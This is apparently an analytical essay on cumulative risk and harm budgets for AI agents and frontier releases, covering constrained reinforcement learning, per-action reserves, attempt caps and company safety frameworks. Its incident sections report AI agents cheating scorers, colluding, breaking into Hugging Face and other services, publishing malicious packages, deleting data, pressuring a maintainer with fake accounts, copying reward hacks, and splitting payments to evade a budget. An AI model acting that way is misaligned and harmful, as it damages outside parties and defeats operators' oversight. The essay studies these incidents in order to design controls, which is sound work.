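Researchers often model such an agent with a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent uses a rule called its policy to pick an action based on its current state. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. Each action has a task cost, and a constrained Markov decision process adds a safety cost, which is never negative, and a safety budget d. The goal is to find the policy with the lowest expected task cost among those whose expected total safety cost is at most d. Unlike in the basic knapsack bandit, where a choice affects only the remaining budget, each action here also affects the agent's next state.

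Because the limit applies to the average, single runs can far exceed it. With d = 10, a policy that has no safety cost in nine runs out of ten and a cost of 100 in the tenth meets the limit exactly. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) saw this happen with a simulated double pendulum, where two algorithms that limit only the average learned to keep safety costs low from some starting positions and ignore them from others.

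### The safety state

Sootla and colleagues instead let the agent see how much of its budget is left. This "safety state", z, starts at the full budget, d, and an action with safety cost l changes it to (z − l)/γ. The discount factor γ gives later costs less weight, but they set it to 1 in their experiments, so z was the remaining budget. Once z falls below zero, every further step has an infinite task cost, which they replace with a large number in practice.

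The agent can learn to behave differently as its budget shrinks. It might take a shortcut that could use up 5 units when it has 30 left, but it would have to take the longer route when it has only 2.

A policy with any chance of overspending has an infinite expected cost. So if the best policy has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget with probability one. But the best policy's expected cost is also infinite if every available policy has some chance of overspending, as might be true for a robot that can always slip on ice.

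On a simulated pendulum with a budget of 30, three standard learning algorithms stayed within the budget in every test run once they had the safety state, while the comparison methods sometimes exceeded it. In a harder robot navigation task, a few runs exceeded the budget even with the safety state. When the researchers hid the safety state (z) from the double-pendulum agent but kept the penalty, the agent left much of its budget unused and did worse at its task. The method does not prevent an agent from exceeding the budget during training. Exceeding it is harmless in a simulation, but not when an agent learns on real customers.

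### Budgets for generated text

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the safety state to language models. The state consists of the prompt, the text so far and the remaining budget, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). The paper's system, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model unchanged. It samples several continuations at a time, estimates how helpful each one is and whether the finished response would stay within the budget, then continues from the best.

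They prove the same guarantee as for the pendulum, under the same condition that a policy with finite cost exists. They also tested InferenceGuard on PKU-SafeRLHF, a standard set of safety prompts, with a budget of 10 per response. It kept 91.04% of responses within the budget for Alpaca-7B, a small model without safety training, and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which had safety training. The theorem describes an optimal policy. InferenceGuard can only approximate that policy because it searches a limited number of continuations, and about 9% of Alpaca's responses still exceeded the budget.

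A response counts as "safe" here if a separately trained cost model assigns it a total of at most 10. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, to future work. The budget resets to 10 with every response, so across a billion conversations it works as a threshold for each response and does not limit total harm.

In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) use one budget for all the steps of an agent's task. Before each step, their system samples possible outcomes and compares the worst of them with the remaining budget. If the step is too risky, the system tries another action, and after several failures it gives a fixed safe reply and stops. When they removed parts of the system one at a time, successful attacks increased most without the shared budget, though many succeeded even with it.

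A running count works as a budget only if the limit stays fixed. *RATION* (2026) describes a system that tracks an agent's cumulative tool use and strictly enforces some limits. But when the agent reaches one of its behavioral thresholds, the system only prompts it to reconsider and then raises that threshold by half. After five such prompts, the threshold is 7.6 times its starting value.

### A price for every action

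*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) treats each action an agent takes as something to insure. The operator sets aside a reserve, and software sorts every action the agent proposes into one of seven classes, using the action's technical specification rather than the agent's own description.

| Class | Example | Fallback if the reserve is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | View an order | None; the action is free |
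| Addition | Save an internal note | None; the action is free |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon below a fixed cap | None; the action is free |
| Reversible change | Update a database row | Record the change without making it |
| Destructive change | Delete a database table | Log the proposal |
| Large payment | Pay a refund above the cap | Draft it for a person to approve |
| External commitment | File a compliance report | Refer it to a person |

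The price of an action is a cautious estimate of how much more loss it could cause than its fallback. The system handles each proposal in three steps:

1. Quote: it works out the class, the fallback and the price.
2. Bind: if the reserve covers the price, it deducts the price and issues a permit for that one action. Otherwise it uses the fallback.
3. Commit: it carries out the action if nothing relevant has changed since the quote. If something has changed, it prices the action again or uses the fallback.

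The agent never holds the password to the database or the payment system, so it cannot act without a permit.

The reserve falls by the quoted price even if the action causes no loss. This lets Chen bound the total losses. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and each price has a 99.95% chance of covering the action's loss. The chance that any of the 100 prices is too low is then at most 5%, so there is at least a 95% chance that the losses never exceed the amount deducted. This depends on each price being as cautious as intended, which Chen had yet to check on separate data.

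### How much reserve an agent needs

Chen measured how much of an agent's "authority" a given reserve releases, meaning the share of the agent's priced actions that go ahead. In most of the environments, more consequential actions have more weight in this share.

| Environment | Data | Reserve for half of authority | Reserve for three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | 5 simulated scenarios | 289 | 651 |
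| Online retail | 30 published agent runs | 576 | 876 |
| Airline bookings | 30 published agent runs | 1,014 | 2,150 |
| Database maintenance | 360 replayed agent runs | 6,457 | Not reached |

(One passage of the paper puts the database figure beyond the tested range, but its abstract and results table both give 6,457.)

The largest reserve is 22 times the smallest. Chen attributes the ranking to how hard the worst actions in each environment are to undo, since a refund has a contractual cap and a deleted table may be permanently lost. With a reserve of 1,000, the refund agent could take every action it proposed, but the database agent could take none that counted against its budget. An operator therefore cannot use the same reserve for all its agents.

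Small changes in the reserve can have large effects. With a reserve of 6,250 units, no database agent deleted a table, and the average loss was $227. With 6,500 units, 53% of the runs included a destructive action, and the average loss rose to $947. Without any limit, the average loss was about $1,075.

Chen also ran a live test in which three models, gpt-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-5.4-mini, worked on a real Postgres database. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed, and the other was to clear out old rows. Without a limit, the mistakes cost $1,350 and $700. With a reserve of 500, none of the 30 runs caused any loss. But deleting the table had a price of about 6,359, so a threshold of 500 per action would have blocked it too. The live test therefore provides little evidence about the benefit of a running total.

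With a reserve of 6,500, both GPT models deleted the table in all five runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two of five and never proposed the deletion in the other three. After a first refusal, the models proposed between 1.0 and 2.4 more priced actions on average, and the model that proposed the most on one task proposed the fewest on the other.

### Splitting a large action into small ones

If small actions don't count against the risk budget, an agent can get around it by splitting a large action into small ones. In one of Chen's tests, the system blocked a $500 refund because it would have used 675 units of the budget and only 500 were in reserve. But the system let through ten $50 coupons, which add up to the same $500, because each was below the cap for small payments and used none of the budget.

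Chen closes the gap by adding up all payments to the same customer within a set period. If the total, E, is more than 50 dollars, the price is 1.5 × (E − 50). The single refund then has the same price as the ten coupons combined, 1.5 × 450 = 675. The system must also price the whole set of coupons before it issues the first one, because otherwise it would keep issuing them until the reserve ran out.

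The remedy works only within the boundary inside which the system adds up payments. A companion paper, Chen's *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), proves that splitting brings no advantage inside one boundary, and describes resistance to gaming as dependent on how the operator draws that boundary. For example, ten customer accounts under different names would each have their own free $50 unless the operator linked them.

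### How many attempts to allow

An agent that keeps trying after a failure has more chances to do something it should not. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, calculates how many attempts an operator can allow. Each attempt can end the task in one of four ways, each with its own hazard (here per attempt):

- s: the agent completes the task within its limits.
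- g: the agent stops safely, for example by asking a person for help.
- e: the agent "escapes", which means it causes an effect outside what the operator allowed.
- d: a monitor stops the agent.

If none of these happens, the agent tries again. Write h for the sum s + g + e + d. If the hazards stay constant, the probability of an escape within K attempts is

(e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

For a tolerance ε, the highest acceptable probability of escape, the largest safe cap on attempts is

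K_max = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

Suppose s is 10%, g is 5%, e is 0.2% and there is no monitor, so h is 15.2%. With a tolerance of 1%, the formula gives 8.66, so the operator can allow eight attempts. The probability of an escape is 0.96% after eight attempts and 1.02% after nine.

No cap on attempts is needed if the tolerance is at least e/h, which is 1.32% here. The agent will usually finish or stop before it escapes, so the total risk of escape never exceeds that figure, however many attempts it has. If the tolerance is below e, even one attempt is too risky, so an operator who accepts only a 0.1% risk could not let this agent start.

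The chance of stopping safely matters most when a task is impossible. If s is zero and the other figures are unchanged, the long-run probability of escape rises from 1.32% to 3.85%, and the cap falls to five attempts. If the agent also never gave up and no monitor could stop it, it would eventually escape. Six of the 22 incidents that Bouke reviews involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its limits.

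The operator can also reduce e, which is the chance that the agent attempts something forbidden multiplied by the chance that the environment lets it succeed. Halving either chance in the original example would lower the long-run probability to 0.66%, so the operator would no longer need a cap to stay below 1%.

Bouke stresses that the bound is not a guarantee, because the hazards may change with the number of attempts left. An agent that knows it is on its last attempt might become more careful, as the safety state is meant to make it, or take more risks. The hazards are also hard to estimate, because none of the 102 agent-safety evaluations that Bouke examined reported all the necessary data.

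The cap limits the risk of one run. If an operator starts 100 independent runs, each with a 0.96% chance of escape, the chance of at least one escape is 62%.

### Harm without a price

Limits on individual agents can fail to contain their combined risk, even when the risk of each action is estimated correctly. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents, each with a cap of $50,000 per order, for a company willing to risk $250,000 in total. When a price alert led many of them to buy at once, every order was within its cap, but the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times its limit. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times the limit. A shared budget, which deducted a cautious estimate of the unrecoverable loss before each order, kept every run within the limit.

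That result assumed correct charges. When charges were half the correct amount, 32% of runs exceeded the limit, and the budget did not show it. When agents misrepresented final transfers as refundable, 77% exceeded it. When charges are too high, the system blocks useful work, but the operator notices this.

All the methods in this section limit only harms that someone has recognized and assigned a value, so an unrecognized harm does not count against the budget. InferenceGuard cannot limit a harm that its cost model fails to detect. Chen's reserve does not fall when an agent reads confidential records, because the system deducts nothing for reading (it counts reads separately but does not deduct for the loss of privacy). The reserve also does not cover actions that bypass the software that sets the deductions. Bouke's model treats a task as completed if the agent does exactly what the operator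 approved, even if the result injures somebody.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler offer a partial remedy. When the system cannot identify an effect, it deducts from the budget the largest amount assigned to any class the effect might belong to. An unfamiliar action then uses up the budget quickly instead of leaving it untouched. This does not help when a familiar action causes an unfamiliar harm, as when an agent sends a routine email with bad medical advice and the recipient follows it.

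## How frontier AI releases are judged now

Before releasing a frontier AI model, a company judges it mainly against a safety framework that the company wrote. The European Union and California have added legal duties, and the US government now asks to examine some models before release. None of the published rules includes a running total of risk or harm.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

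In 2024 Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguished between two ways to decide that a model is too dangerous. A capability threshold is an ability that would make a model too risky without further safeguards, such as helping a science graduate produce a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on the risk itself. Their example is a limit on how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

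Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, but capabilities are easier to test. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those. They would give risk thresholds a larger role if risk estimates became more reliable. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

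Companies have adopted capability thresholds more readily than the numerical risk limits that were supposed to justify them. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in force since April 2026, sets "risk thresholds" that specify no probability or amount of harm. Meta rates a model's risk as "high" if its release could "substantially contribute" to one of several catastrophe scenarios. To assess cyberattack risk, Meta first gives the model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking puzzles. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise, the model counts as high risk until it has taken harder tests, such as breaking into a simulated corporate network without setting off an alarm.

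Capabilities have also become harder to judge. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like. The current threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research doubles the pace of AI progress.

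METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, later examined Anthropic's assessment of this risk with access to extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, and considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The reviewers were surer about the level of risk than about whether the models had crossed this capability threshold, although the threshold is supposed to be easier to apply.

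### Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns the automation of research. The fourth concerns AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

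Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about such constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

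Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument and Anthropic's precautions are weaker than theirs. It may pause in other situations but has not promised to.

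Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report has to assess the risk that remains after safeguards, for each type of threat and overall, and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. Outside review is mandatory only in some cases. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the report itself as evidence, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions.

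Past incidents can change these assessments. Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low" after several cybersecurity incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic treated the incidents as evidence about future risk. A harm budget would also deduct the harm they caused from the allowance, even if Anthropic had since fixed the problem.

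### Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Meta's framework allows the release of a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce its risk to "moderate or lower". For models in the worst category, "critical", the framework used to prescribe "Stop". In April 2026, Meta changed this to "Develop with Mitigations", which lets work continue if the company judges the remaining risk acceptable. The same revision widened the high-risk category to include models that contribute substantially to a catastrophe but aren't essential to it.

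In Meta's example of how effective a safeguard has to be, a model tested on biological weapons must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical attacks to get past its safeguards. Like other thresholds, these stay the same however many people attack the model.

Meta also limits the framework to catastrophes that are immediate or impossible to remedy. It handles harms that build up gradually through other processes.

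The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of capability. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes precautions at each stage of a model's life. Researchers first contain the model in isolated test environments, then test its alignment and monitor it closely while employees use it, and finally protect against misuse and misalignment when the public has access.

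The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for individual models. When a model reaches one, the company reviews the argument that the model's safeguards are adequate before releasing it.

### Rules from governments

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs it must define its own risk tiers for each model, based at least partly on capabilities, and decide in advance which tiers it will accept. If the risk turns out to be unacceptable, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model until it has reduced the risk. The developer may also have to update its risk assessment after a serious incident.

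California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but no official has to approve a release.

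OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU code. The framework too counts deaths and damage from a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Forty incidents that each killed ten people would cause 400 deaths, but none would reach a limit of 50.

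The US federal rules are less clear. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, 2026). That month the government also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders cannot tell what limit it applies, if any.

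| Rules | Capability or risk? | One model or a total? | Does past harm change permission? | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability, then an argument about risk | Thresholds per model; reports cover many models at one date | Only as evidence of future risk | Stronger safeguards; promised delays in two situations |
| Meta | Called risk, mostly tested as capability | One model | It can prompt a new assessment | Safeguards before release or further development |
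| OpenAI (2025 version) | Capability | One model | Only as evidence of future risk | Safeguards before release; at Critical, also during development |
| Google DeepMind (2025 version) | Capability | One model | Only as evidence of future risk | Safeguards and a review before release |
| EU code | Both | One model | It can require a new assessment | Hold back, restrict or withdraw the model |
| SB 53 | The developer chooses; the law defines catastrophic risk | One incident | Developers must report serious incidents | Fines for breaking the developer's own framework |
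| US framework | Not public | One model at a time, so far | Not public | Staggered release in one case |

### How close the Risk Reports come to a total

No cumulative account of risk or harm appears in Anthropic's policy, Meta's framework, the 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, the EU code or SB 53.

Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a harm budget because they add up risk across products. Anthropic says they "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But each report describes the situation on one date and doesn't add in the risk from earlier reports. Anthropic could publish ten half-yearly reports that each accurately describe a 0.5% chance of catastrophe as "low", and none of them would include the combined 4.9% chance over the five years.

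The reports would also need numbers that someone could add. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues, for example, that expected harm from known misalignment is "low". Readers can't tell from the ratings alone whether two "low" risks add up to another "low" or to something worse.

Meta does track one cumulative quantity, but it is computing power, not harm. After a significant update to a released model, the company compares the computing power used with the total for the last version that had a published safety report. A substantial increase requires a new report but does not reduce any harm allowance. Tracking the total makes it harder to avoid scrutiny by splitting a large update into many small ones, as Chen's refund agent could do with its coupons.

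### Judging risk against competitors

Some developers may take their competitors' models into account when they judge their own. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis, and defines it as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If the absolute risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument to go ahead, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both approve the report. Anthropic's policy does not limit how many times it may use the argument.

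OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The argument has some force, because one company's restraint protects few people if a dangerous capability is already freely available and nobody can withdraw it. But the comparison has to be repeated for each release, and the set of available models keeps growing. Suppose the chance of a certain kind of attack is 1% a year without frontier AI, and each new model is allowed to raise the current chance by up to 5% of its value. Suppose also that the industry releases ten models a year, and each one uses the full allowance.

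| Releases so far | Chance of an attack per year | Increase over the previous model | Increase over a world without frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.63% | 5% | 63% |
| 20 | 2.65% | 5% | 165% |
| 30 | 4.32% | 5% | 332% |

After three years, the yearly chance has more than quadrupled, even though every model passed. The chance of at least one attack over those years is about 6.7%, compared with 3.0% if there had been no releases. If the rule had compared every model with the original 1%, it would have blocked the second release.

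The choice of baseline matters a great deal, and the company frameworks are inconsistent about it. Meta considers only catastrophes that people could not cause with existing tools and without general-purpose AI, so earlier AI models are left out of the comparison. Yet it defines an uplift study, an experiment on how much a model helps people with a task, as one where the control group can use existing AI models. The measured help could then shrink as those models improve, even if the new model is just as dangerous. Anthropic uses a fixed baseline for new biological and chemical weapons. It asks whether a model can replace experts a team would need in a world with, for example, only the best AI models of 2023.

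Marginal analysis also lets every company disclaim the same risk. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 1% with no capable models on the market, 1.9% with one company's model and 2% with two. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would lower the chance by only 0.1 percentage points. These marginal contributions add up to 0.2 points, but the two models together raise the chance by 1 point. A harm budget that counted only each company's marginal risk would omit the other 0.8 points.

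### Models held back in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

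OpenAI made a threshold decision, comparing one model with a standard without having to count the risk from its earlier releases. The decision was a costly one for a company to make voluntarily. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

A month earlier, OpenAI's decision to slow down had depended more on past events. It paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as background the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. Because the two came together, it is hard to know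 whether the break-in alone would have led to a pause. OpenAI had not published how many such incidents would trigger one.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would hold back its latest model for six weeks and limit its employees' use of it. In an essay that day, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the filters meant to detect misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei was also open to governments slowing AI development by limiting the computing power used for AI research, but he preferred that they block new models until developers have matching safeguards.

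That preferred rule is also a threshold, because a developer could resume as soon as its safeguards were good enough. Under a harm budget, better safeguards would reduce how much of the allowance the new model used, but would not restore what earlier models had used.

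## What should count against an AI harm budget

Two sets of break-ins by AI models in 2026 make good test cases for a charging rule, because plausible rules price them very differently.

### Two sets of break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI set agents to work on a collection of hacking exercises. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Their most common reason was to learn how the exercises' automatic scorer worked. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). They reached five customer datasets, among other material (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, 2026), and entered accounts at four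 other online services (eSecurity Planet, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, 2026).

The four break-ins that Anthropic assessed in September were unrelated. In each case, the instructions for a hacking exercise told a Claude model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public store of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model entered a security company's database with a login that one of them had leaked. Over four runs of the same exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 confused a real company with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it realized they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort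 its task.

| Charging rule | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| One charge per incident | 1 | 4 |
| One charge per agent or run that took part | About 700 | 7 |
| One charge per outside organization or service entered | 5 | At least 4 |
| One charge per reported death or injury | 0 | 0 |
| Only harm from customers' use | 0 | 0 |

If the budget counts incidents, Anthropic's break-ins use four times as much of it as OpenAI's, but if it counts agents, they use a hundredth as much. Neither count measures what the victims lost. Hugging Face might have lost the same data to 70 agents as to 700, since the agents shared one way in. The amount deducted for harm should depend on the data exposed, the records deleted and the cost of repair at each organization. The number of agents is better used as evidence of how likely another break-in is.

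### Harm that would have happened anyway

A harm budget should count only harm that the AI system causes. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT users, or 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. Counting every one as a harm would overstate the harm ChatGPT caused and exhaust almost any budget. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would overstate it further, because it would count the same people repeatedly.

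The budget should count only the excess over what would have happened without the chatbot. If 0.069% of the same people would have shown such signs anyway, the excess is 8,000 people a week, and if 0.06% would have, it is 80,000. We can't tell from the 0.07% alone which is closer.

OpenAI could measure part of the excess by giving each new model to a random group of users first. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.077% at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 2.4 million users in each group, or 0.3% of its users. Detecting a rise one-tenth as large would take about 225 million users per group. Such a trial compares a new model with an old one, not with having no chatbot. It also shows only the net effect, so 10,000 people harmed and 10,000 helped would appear as no change. Users might also confide more in a model they trust, which would raise the count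 without hurting anyone.

Causation is also hard to establish when a criminal could have used a rival's model. In the earlier example of two companies whose models together raise the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 2%, each could disclaim all but 0.1 percentage points of the increase. One remedy, which economists call the Shapley value, is to average a company's contribution over every order in which the models could have been released. The first model released adds 0.9 points and the second adds 0.1, so 0.5 points count against each company, and the two shares add up to the full point. With ten companies, this method requires a risk estimate for each of 1,024 combinations of models, so a regulator would probably have to use a cruder one, such as dividing the total in proportion to usage.

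### One unit or several

If a budget values a death at $10 million, a hundred thousand thefts of $100 use up as much of it as one death. A developer who prevents that many thefts may then cause another death without exceeding the total. *Evaluation Blindness* makes a similar trade by weighting one critical failure the same as six minor ones. Separate budgets for deaths, money and privacy prevent such trades, because the developer has to act as soon as any one of them is used up.

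Small budgets are more likely than large ones to be exceeded by chance. Suppose a developer has five separate budgets of six incidents a year and expects four incidents of each type. If incidents are independent, each budget has an 11% chance of being exceeded, and the chance that at least one of the five is exceeded is 44%. A single budget of 30 incidents, with 20 expected, would have about a 1% chance of being exceeded.

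A few broad budgets are therefore better than one or a dozen. Bodily harm needs its own budget. Financial losses can share one because they are all measured in money, and privacy breaches could have another that counts the people affected. Opus 4.7's break-in would then count against two budgets, with the deleted records as a financial loss and the downloaded user data as a privacy breach.

### Near misses

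In July 2026, during hacking tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) judged this near miss serious but found no real-world harm. The model took unauthorized actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Across all seven models tested, investigators counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*).

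A budget that counts only completed harm would not count this, even though the outcome depended on whether one person accepted the code. Luck may also have played a part when Anthropic's research model stopped its attack, because the model kept attacking in most of the new runs when Anthropic restarted the original from various points.

A risk budget can count near misses, much as US nuclear inspectors estimate how likely a broken valve was to lead to an accident, even if none followed. The same risk should not be deducted twice, though. If 0.1 percentage points were deducted at release and a near miss shows that the true risk was 0.3, another 0.2 should be deducted. Counting near misses penalizes developers for noticing them, but deducting less for those they report themselves would help.

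### Misusers, testers and owners of copies

If criminals steal $50 million with a model's help and would have stolen $40 million without it, $10 million counts against the budget. The criminals are to blame for the whole $50 million, but a harm budget measures the harm a deployment adds. The developer can reduce that harm by changing who gets access and what the model refuses. A rule that exempted misuse would also leave out biological attacks, one of the main dangers covered by the companies' safety frameworks.

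A harm budget should count harm to outsiders whether the model was being tested or used by customers. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models all happened during tests, so a budget that covered only customers' use would leave them out. Hugging Face, one of the outsiders affected, had not agreed to take part in a test. The case for counting damage to a company's own computers is weaker, because the company bears that loss itself.

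These incidents are a poor guide to the risk from released products. OpenAI argues in its technical report that the safeguards it uses in production would have detected the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic found that the misuse filters on one of its public models would have blocked three of its four break-ins. A regulator could deduct the harm that occurred from the budget without estimating the harm from released products by multiplying the rate in tests by the number of customers.

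Harm in AISI's tests is harder to assign to a budget. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its normal practice at the time, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. If such harm counted against Anthropic's budget, Anthropic would have a reason to keep independent testers away. Harm in government tests could instead raise the model's estimated risk without being deducted from the developer's budget. Contractors' tests should not get this exemption, because a developer could then avoid deductions by paying another firm to run its tests. An outside firm built the exercises in all four of Anthropic's incidents.

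For a model with published weights, the charge against the harm budget for all future harm depends heavily on how long people keep using the copies. If copies cause 100 harms in the first year and harm falls by 30% a year as use declines, the eventual total is about 333. If it falls by only 10% a year, the total is 1,000. Other people may also remove the model's safeguards and republish it. They would need their own charges for the harm they add, but many will be anonymous or abroad, so in practice the original developer's charge has to include a guess at what they will do.

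### Harms that spread

AI agents can copy each other's misbehavior, so one incident may make the next more likely. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents could pass an automatic check by cheating. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. Among agents that saw only honest work, 4% cheated, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026).

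Catching the cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Cheating also carried over to new tasks. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

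Suppose each incident sets off R further incidents on average. If R is below 1, an original incident leads to an average total of 1/(1 − R) incidents, including itself. That is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. The yearly total also becomes much less predictable. If an operator expects 100 independent incidents a year, the total will typically vary by about 10 either way. In a standard model of random spread, with the same average and R at 0.9, it will typically vary by about 100, so a budget of 150 incidents could easily run out. The budget should therefore count the incidents that an original incident is likely to set off as well as the incident itself.

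According to Greenblatt (2026), a co-author of METR's report, one agent in the Hugging Face attack designed a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's server return unrelated files, and within hours hundreds of agents were using it. Testing one agent alone would have missed this spread.

R varies widely between models and settings. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty check in all 84 of Vaid's trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's coding assistant on it 200 times. The assistant never copied the cheat, but it also never removed it, leaving it for the next agent. An operator would have to measure R for its own models and ways of working.

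### Harm that nobody sees

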